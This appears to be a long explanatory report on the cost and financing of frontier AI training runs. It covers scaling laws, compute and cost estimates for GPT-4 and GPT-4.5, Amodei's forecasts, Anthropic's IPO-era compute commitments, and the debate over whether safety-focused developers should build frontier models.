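# Ten-billion-dollar AI training runs and whether safety-focused developers should take part

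## What a frontier training run is and who must decide whether to pay for one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. A developer produces one through a training run, a single computation that occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for months. A frontier developer now spends billions of dollars a year on these runs and the experiments that lead up to them. Few organisations can raise that much. Several that have done so began with the declared aim of making AI safe, and people who share that aim have long disagreed about whether building frontier models serves it.

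### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute

A frontier model starts out as a large language model, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the model. At each step, the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Any ability the model gains in grammar or chemistry comes from getting better at prediction, rather than from rules someone wrote into it.

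Engineers track this with a number called the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The important figure is the average loss over a large sample of text the model has not seen before. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

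A pretrained model continues text. Reinforcement learning does much to turn it into a model that answers questions and finishes jobs. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn at this stage. The stage that makes a model worth paying for is therefore also one of the main places where a developer tries to make it safe.

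The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. "Compute" is the trade's word for the total amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations, and a simple rule gives its size for pretraining:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, if every parameter is active for every token.

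Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 newer chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. Developers use the same chips to answer customers' questions and run research experiments, so a developer that commits to a very large run gives up revenue and research for as long as the run lasts.

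A final training run is the computation that directly produces a released model. Research compute is all the computation a developer uses to develop models, including trial runs, the generation of training data, models that are never released, and the final runs. The final run can be a small part of the total. In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A price quoted for "a training run" may cover only the final run or the whole programme behind it.

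### Why developers keep scaling up

Developers pay for more compute because it has bought better models with unusual regularity. The evidence that persuaded many of them is Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the researchers wrote at OpenAI. They trained many models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, on datasets that ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each. The shape of a model hardly mattered. Its size, the amount of data and the amount of compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each when the other two were not holding it back. For compute, spent in the best proportions, the fitted law was

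$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. That is an improvement of 11 per cent for a tenfold outlay, and the next 11 per cent costs ten times as much again.

Described this way, a larger run looks like a poor bargain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, stresses how modest the gains in loss are and adds a minimum loss to the formula, since no model can predict text perfectly. It also treats the law as a description of the range that researchers have measured, which may not hold beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of this in their data.

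The bargain is attractive because small reductions in loss have accompanied very large gains in what models can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives its internal record of this. Measured on the company's own code, the model behind the original ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss therefore fell by less than a quarter between a model that could converse fluently and one that could do original mathematical research. Better algorithms and data contributed to that fall along with compute, and reinforcement learning added abilities that loss does not measure at all. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore forecast its next model's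 loss fairly well but has much less idea what the model will be able to do. Investors may like that uncertainty, but it is a large part of what worries safety researchers.

Scaling has progressed unevenly. In 2025 GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed, GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, and the press declared the trend over. Transformer gives two other explanations: companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason step by step, which fits the idea that effort had moved away from pretraining. Pretraining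 has since picked up again. OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute.

### Developers that began with safety

In this report, a safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier models and gives reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for its existence. The definition is based on stated purpose because people dispute whether such companies do reduce the risks.

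DeepMind is the earliest important case. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and the following year Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because Musk feared what would happen if Google had the technology to itself. The nonprofit form was supposed to keep the work free of investors' demands. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm because it needed far more money for compute than donors were giving. The business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

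Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research at OpenAI, founded it in January 2021 with a group of OpenAI colleagues, including his sister Daniela, after disagreements over safety and OpenAI's direction. The founders also included Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who had all co-written the scaling paper and so had better reason than almost anyone to think that more compute would soon yield much more powerful systems.

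Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds its own models instead of operating as an institute that studies other people's. It argues mainly that safety research needs frontier models, because the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability and because some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to show it convincingly, which the company expected to be possible only by working with large models. The document acknowledges that this research could itself hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. To limit that risk, Anthropic kept the first Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research and put it on the market the next year, when publicly available models had come closer to it.

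### Who faces the decision

Founders must first decide whether to start another frontier developer at all, knowing that it will have to keep paying for larger runs to remain one. Its board then has the formal power to refuse each run and each multi-year chip contract, so it matters who sits on the board and who put them there. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outside shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders, so the decision whether to train rests with a small number of identifiable people.

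Funders decide whether a developer has the money to start, and later whether it can afford a larger training run. A philanthropist who cares about AI risk may end up funding both safety research and a faster race between developers, with no practical way to fund only one.

Researchers must also decide whether to take part when an AI company offers them a job. The choice is awkward because the companies have the compute. According to a Big Technology profile, Amodei left academic biology in 2014 for the Chinese search company Baidu, where the AI researcher Andrew Ng had a budget of $100 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) looks back on "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." A researcher who turns down such a job stays out of the race but may lose access to the models most worth studying.

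All of these people have something to gain from approving a run. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it did not explain how founders, funders and employees would resist the enormous incentives they would all face to accelerate.

### The main positions

Supporters of taking part argue that several companies and states can build powerful AI, so one careful group can't prevent it by abstaining, and that how dangerous it turns out to be depends on how people build it. A careful developer at the frontier can invent and publish safety techniques, and can inform the public and lawmakers about what the newest systems do. It can also create what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which rivals adopt safer practices because job candidates and customers start asking for them. Supporters grant that a leading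 company also speeds up the field, but they hold that the total risk is still lower than it would be without the careful developer. They add that AI's benefits, above all in medicine, are large enough that abstaining would also harm people.

Opponents of taking part agree that AI is dangerous but conclude that a safety-minded person does more good elsewhere. They argue that another strong competitor makes the others hurry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to run its "race to the top" on safety, and so draws rivals into both races. He judges what Anthropic offers as the top to be still woefully inadequate. Opponents also expect that a developer that must earn billions to pay for its next model will find reasons to loosen its safety commitments,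 which are its public promises to test, delay or withhold models under stated conditions. They fear the result will be a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety so as not to fall behind.

A third group holds that no company should carry out such training for now, whatever its intentions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Others want a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it. Those who call for a halt think that the science of controlling such systems does not yet exist, and that a conscientious developer needs it as much as a reckless one. On this view, a halt has to bind every developer, so governments must impose it. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument in principle. It said in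 2023 that safety might prove unsolvable, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Anthropic and those calling for a halt disagree about whether that is already the case, or so likely that the world should act as if it were.

### December 2026

Anthropic, once a small laboratory arguing that it needed large models, now has them, including three it has not released. In November it became the first leading model developer to go public (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the whole industry should pace itself, slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's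 internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

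## Working out what a training run costs

"A ten-billion-dollar training run" can mean at least five things. The amortised cost of the final run is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, usually plus electricity. The cloud rental price is what a cloud company would charge for the same hours on the same chips. The purchase price of the cluster is the cost of buying all the chips, servers and network equipment. The full cost of developing the model includes experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. Headlines about "training costs" often refer to a developer's spending on research compute for a whole year, which covers many models.

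If a board approves one of these sums and is billed for another, the bill could differ from the budget by a factor of twenty. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures to calculate the cost of GPT-4 in four of the five ways.

| What the price covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | roughly $80 million |
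| Full development, including staff | roughly $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million |
| A year's research compute | no estimate |

The $40 million and the $800 million are the researchers' estimates. Their rental prices were on average about twice their amortised costs, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. They estimate that the amortised hardware cost of all the work on GPT-4, including experiments, was $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the development cost of the four models they studied most closely, and staff costs, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent. Applying the hardware percentages to GPT-4 gives the range in the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the training cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), which fits the development cost better than the cost of the final run.

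### How the GPT-4 estimate works

A chip is still worth something when a training run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value the chip loses while the run occupies it. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The researchers therefore took their rate of depreciation from the historical improvement in the performance that a dollar of GPU buys, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in twelve months. The cost of the run, before electricity, is then

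$$\text{amortised cost} \approx V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10, \qquad V = \frac{P}{10^{0.14t}}$$

where *P* is the purchase price per chip with its share of the server and network, *t* is the chip's age in years when training starts, *V* is what it is worth by then, *H* is the number of chip-hours and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

GPT-4, for example, was trained on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures. The purchase price of $800 million works out to about $32,000 a chip. The chips were Nvidia A100s, which came out in May 2020, and the researchers allow 90 days for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the chips were about 1.75 years old when the run began and had kept about 57 per cent of their value, or $455 million. Over 95 days of training they lost 8.4 per cent of that remaining value, about $38 million. Electricity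 brings the total to roughly the $40 million in the table.

The low figure depends on somebody having a use for the chips after the run. If nobody does, the owner has spent $800 million. The researchers similarly say that amortised costs suit questions about the economics of models over time, while purchase costs better indicate how much capital a newcomer needs and how much money it puts at risk.

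Cost estimates for individual models are imprecise. For a model trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run may have been anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. Estimates of purchase prices are more precise, to within a factor of two either way. Raising or lowering the depreciation rate within reason changes the costs by at most 15 per cent.

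Only two models were available to check the method against, because only their developers had published both the hardware used and the money spent. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an openly published model from an international research project, the budget suggests about $1.2 million, which is more than the amortised estimate and less than the rental one.

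Cottier and colleagues still recommend amortised costs, because most frontier developers in their data owned their chips or had private deals that undercut public rental rates. That advice suits Google better than OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the argument over safety. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), those two own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. They pay by the chip-hour, so the rental figure is the better starting point for their budgets, even though they can negotiate a lower price.

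### The growth rate

Cottier and colleagues estimated how fast costs were rising from 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. The amortised cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. The cost of renting the hardware and the cost of buying it each grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Growth was faster, around threefold a year, when the researchers left out models trained on Google's own chips, which Google does not sell and whose cost they had to estimate.

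GPT-4's training run cost $40 million in March 2023. If that cost grows 2.4 times a year, it reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027 and $10 billion in the middle of 2029, or anywhere between 2028 and 2031 if the true rate lies elsewhere in the interval. The purchase price of the cluster started at $800 million and, growing 2.5 times a year, reaches $10 billion at about the end of 2025. Two people who accept the same trend can therefore disagree by three and a half years about when the ten-billion-dollar run arrives, because one is pricing the run and the other the cluster.

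### What ten billion dollars buys

Converting money into computation takes one more formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{s \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

Here *F* is the number of floating-point operations in the run, *s* is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, *u* is utilisation (the fraction of that speed the run achieves) and *p* is the price of a chip for an hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

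At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours, enough to run a million chips for about 208 days. Denain and Wu assume the chips are Nvidia's H800, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation, the run would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times as many as the trillion-parameter run worked out earlier from the 6*ND* rule.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu consider prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation from 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. The least favourable combination yields about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations and the most favourable about 8.3 × 10²⁷. Calculating at lower numerical precision raises the chip's top speed by half. A developer that moves effort from pretraining into reinforcement learning will get fewer operations for its money, because the model spends much of its time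 generating attempts, which uses the hardware poorly. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so even specialists are guessing.

The formula can also convert operations into cost, which gives a rough ceiling for most of the Claude models of 2026, since they stayed below 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million at 25 per cent utilisation and about $560 million at 10 per cent. Anthropic spends billions a year on research, but the final training runs for most of its models evidently cost a few hundred million dollars at most, unless its chips were far more expensive or far less heavily used than these assumptions allow.

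GPT-4.5's training run is the best-documented large run since GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. Using all the low values would give $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. If costs rise from $400 million by a factor of 2.4 each year, starting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, they will reach $10 billion after about 3.7 years, in late 2028.

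More recent data suggest a slower climb. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the amortised cost, in 2023 prices, of the most expensive run in Epoch's database. By July 2026 the record was about ten times GPT-4's cost, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about twofold a year, the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval. At the older rate, the record would have been over $700 million by then. Part of the shortfall may be due to missing data, because the database includes a run only if someone has been able to estimate its cost, and developers have become more secretive as runs have grown.

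### The final run's share of research spending

Final training runs take up a minority of a frontier developer's research money. Denain and Wu estimated the share at three companies: MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training in 2024, and $1 billion for research that the company was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the $3 billion to get $5 billion of research compute.

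The researchers used a similar method for all three companies. They matched about a year of each company's research spending with the models it released over a period starting and ending roughly one quarter later, because developers pay for a model some months before releasing it. They estimated the number of operations used to train each model and converted it to dollars with the formula above. For the Chinese companies, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, utilisation and any missing compute figures. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

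Each share is very uncertain. A good part of MiniMax's comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. At OpenAI, the GPT-4.5 run alone would be 3 per cent of the $5 billion at the lowest estimate of its cost and 24 per cent at the highest. Still, final runs would make up less than half of the spending at all three companies unless the estimates were badly wrong. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs.

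These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cottier and colleagues, who estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. At that median, a model with a $10 billion final run would need about $22 billion of compute in total. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, the same run would be accompanied by more than $100 billion of research compute.

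Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Cottier and colleagues count only the experiments that led to one particular model, using evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure, all from 2022 or earlier. Denain and Wu count everything the company did, including basic research and models it never sold. Frontier developers may also have begun to experiment much more since 2022, but the two sets of figures are too different to show how much more. A board weighing one additional run can reasonably use the narrower multiple, but founders who intend to stay at the frontier for years have to plan for the wider one. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them which ones to skip. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, though Z.ai's does not.

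### Research compute by the year

OpenAI's research spending has grown much faster than any estimate for a single run. It rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to a company projection for training reported by The Decoder. The company expected to spend just over $25 billion on training in 2026, according to a press report quoted in Instapundit's *Hey, Big Spender*. Epoch's figures agree well with both the 2025 and 2026 numbers. It reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the previous year's amount. Research took around half of the 2025 total, and the rest went to inference, which means running models for customers.

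Anthropic spends less, but its spending has risen just as steeply. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Its IPO prospectus shows that it spent $8.95 billion on all computing in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes for all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year figure went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would spend about $12 billion on these uses in a full year.

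The projections for later years come from confidential documents that OpenAI and Anthropic showed investors before funding rounds in early 2026 and that the Wall Street Journal obtained. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for research in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. Instapundit's extract adds that the figure would be slightly higher in 2029 and fall below $100 billion in 2030 (the blog prints "million", evidently a slip). Anthropic expected its spending to pass $30 billion in 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts OpenAI's training expenses alone at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

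These are plans, and OpenAI has repeatedly revised its plans upwards. Early in 2025 it expected to burn about $11 billion of cash in 2028. By the third quarter it expected to burn $47 billion, and in documents from early 2026 the figure is $85 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company told investors in February of a target of about $600 billion of compute by 2030, and that a July presentation gave $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Both sums include serving customers, and some of the difference may come from the word "infrastructure". The $121 billion predates the July presentation and may well be too low. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* reports spending accelerating sharply in the second half of 2026, beyond what the company had forecast. OpenAI could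 also decide to spend less. According to Investor.bg, a spokesperson said the company was able to cut its training costs but expected a strong return on them.

Much of the information a board would want for comparison is secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the cost of their final runs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research" in its accounts. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of computing between training, research and customers, so Tom's Hardware worked out the split from other lines in the prospectus. Google does not say how many of its chips Google DeepMind gets, and Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. Outsiders can follow some companies' yearly totals quite closely but have only estimates for any single run.

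### Amodei's forecasts

In August 2023, Dario Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model," Fortune reported. In April 2024, according to Cottier and colleagues, he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. This moved his date for a $10 billion model back slightly, to 2025 or early 2026.

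Cottier and colleagues took the $1 billion forecast to mean an amortised cost. By that measure, both the $1 billion and $10 billion forecasts were too high. GPT-4.5, the largest run of 2024 with a public estimate, probably cost less than half a billion dollars even at rental prices, although the top of Epoch's range passes one billion. The $10 billion forecast was much further off, since the most expensive run in Epoch's database in July 2026 was still in the hundreds of millions.

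Using rental prices does not make the prediction for 2025 correct. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute that year across all its models and experiments, and Anthropic spent less than half of that, so neither can have spent $10 billion on one final run. Google DeepMind's costs are not public, but such a run would have used a million H100s for seven months, and Epoch's central estimate is that the laboratory had the equivalent of about 1.6 million at the end of the year. OpenAI could have done a run of that size in 2026, when its research budget reached $25 billion, but it would have taken two-fifths of the budget, and there is no public sign of one.

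The forecasts are much more accurate as predictions about clusters. Even at $32,000 a chip, the price implied by OpenAI's older hardware, the machines behind GPT-4.5 would have cost between $1.3 billion and $3.2 billion to buy, so billion-dollar clusters existed by 2024. At that price, $10 billion buys about 310,000 chips, or fewer of the newer, more expensive ones. By December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million. It is not public whether either had used $10 billion worth of chips for a single run, but both had access to several times that much hardware.

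Multiplying GPT-4.5's $400 million by Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2, to cover full development, gives about $880 million of compute. Staff costs would have taken the total past $1 billion, much as Amodei said. A $10 billion model in 2025 would have needed more than OpenAI's entire research compute for the year, or development that began well before 2025. The figures neither confirm nor rule out a $10 billion model in 2026.

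Amodei was talking about models and training runs, and for those he was too early, probably by several years. He was nearly right on the most generous reading, which counts all the research compute a company buys in a year. OpenAI spent close to $10 billion on it in 2025 and far more in 2026, when Anthropic was also spending at a rate above $10 billion a year. He did foresee roughly how much money a company would soon need to stay at the frontier, though much of it went into experiments and unreleased models instead of a single final run.

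Judging by OpenAI's own projections, a ten-billion-dollar run might come in 2028. If final runs still took 9.6 per cent of research compute spending, they would cost about $2.4 billion in 2026, shared among all the company's new models. The same share of the $121 billion projected for 2028 is about $12 billion. Extending GPT-4.5's cost at 2.4 times a year gives a similar date, late 2028, but the two estimates are not independent, since both start from what OpenAI spent in 2024. The first estimate also assumes that OpenAI would put most of a year's final-run budget into a single model, as it seems to have done with GPT-4.5.

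## Raising the money and the obligations that come with it

Few companies could pay for research on this scale from their own earnings, and the outsiders who supply the money expect something in return. Anthropic's accounts show how this works in unusual detail, because the company had to publish them to go public. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It amended the filing in November and listed on Nasdaq on the 19th.

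Anthropic uses investors' capital to secure computing capacity years ahead, under contracts that fix what it must pay. It needs a great deal of revenue to meet those payments. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so delaying a new model for safety reasons is expensive.

### From capital to fixed payments

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion. It has to commit money early because computing capacity takes a long time to arrive. The company usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Before building data centres, suppliers want assurance that the customer will pay, so they ask for minimum spending over many years.

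Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it uses less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. Its agreements with Google and Microsoft have similar terms. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later.

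Anthropic also leases Google's chips in a deal with the chipmaker Broadcom, and lenders put up much of the money. Epoch AI reports that investors led by funds under Apollo's management have committed to lend $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages as the machines are installed. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying them. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on the equipment, and Broadcom must pay them up to a fixed limit.

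Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, releasing each one only when Anthropic reaches a set level of computing capacity. If Anthropic slowed its expansion, it would wait longer for the money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the rating agencies see some risk that it will fail to pay.

### What the reported totals count

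Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $450 billion to $900 billion. They count many of the same commitments, and most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in an early draft of the prospectus |
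| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Over $600 billion | Cloud agreements and the Broadcom leases |
| About $800 billion | Outsiders' sums of firm commitments and possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total at 30 September 2026 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in a later amendment |

The Wall Street Journal took the $450 billion from a draft prospectus. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* repeats the Journal's figure of over $600 billion, which also includes the Broadcom leases, at about $161 billion. Reuters got its $518 billion from an earlier draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists the parts: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion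 for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom commitments make up the 80 per cent that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

Those four deals also account for Fortune's figure of $417 billion, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports. The Google minimum had risen to $114.5 billion by the time of the public filing, which brings the total for the four deals to almost exactly $417 billion. Fortune then added $125–150 billion for chips that Anthropic has reserved but not yet agreed to buy at a fixed price.

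Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch each added up the deals themselves and got about $800 billion. MarketWatch's $807 billion combines fixed obligations with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out. The separately reported deals total about $794 billion, counting each at its upper limit and including the reserved chips and an enlarged agreement with SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

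Anthropic left its total obligations blank in the first public version of the S-1 and filled in the figure a week later. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives the total as $895.4 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the later figure of $900.9 billion. Both figures exclude another $150–175 billion of planned purchases with no fixed price. The named cloud and chip deals come to $630 billion at most, which leaves at least $265 billion of the $895.4 billion for something else. Data centre leases most likely account for it, since some of the obligations run until 2045.

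A board most needs to know how much Anthropic must pay each year, which neither the $800 billion total nor the $450 billion total shows. The larger figure overstates what Anthropic owes because it includes some capacity the company can cancel or may never order, and the smaller one leaves out leases it cannot cancel.

### What the payments require

Anthropic has committed to pay about $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The committed payments, which exclude staff pay, therefore slightly exceed a year's revenue at that rate.

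Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under its SpaceX contract, over terms extending into 2029. According to the S-1 passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which should be in December 2026. That is $37.2 billion a year, or 55 per cent of annualised third-quarter revenue.

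The comparison overstates the contract's risk. In the early draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic could cancel most of the SpaceX arrangement with 90 days' notice. If the enlarged deal has the same terms, the company is committed to paying roughly $9 billion at any one time. The chips will also help earn the revenue that pays for them. Revenue is rising, and one more quarter of growth at the third quarter's rate would reduce SpaceX's share to 37 per cent.

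The bills also rise, from $69.8 billion next year to an average of $116 billion a year for the rest of the period through 2030, for a total of about $447.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $116 billion of computing would correspond to about $242 billion of revenue, 3.6 times the third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. But the company has warned investors not to expect growth at comparable rates, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Most customers pay for what they use and can use less next month, while Anthropic's infrastructure costs are largely fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company tells investors that slower growth than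 it expects could leave it short of cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements.

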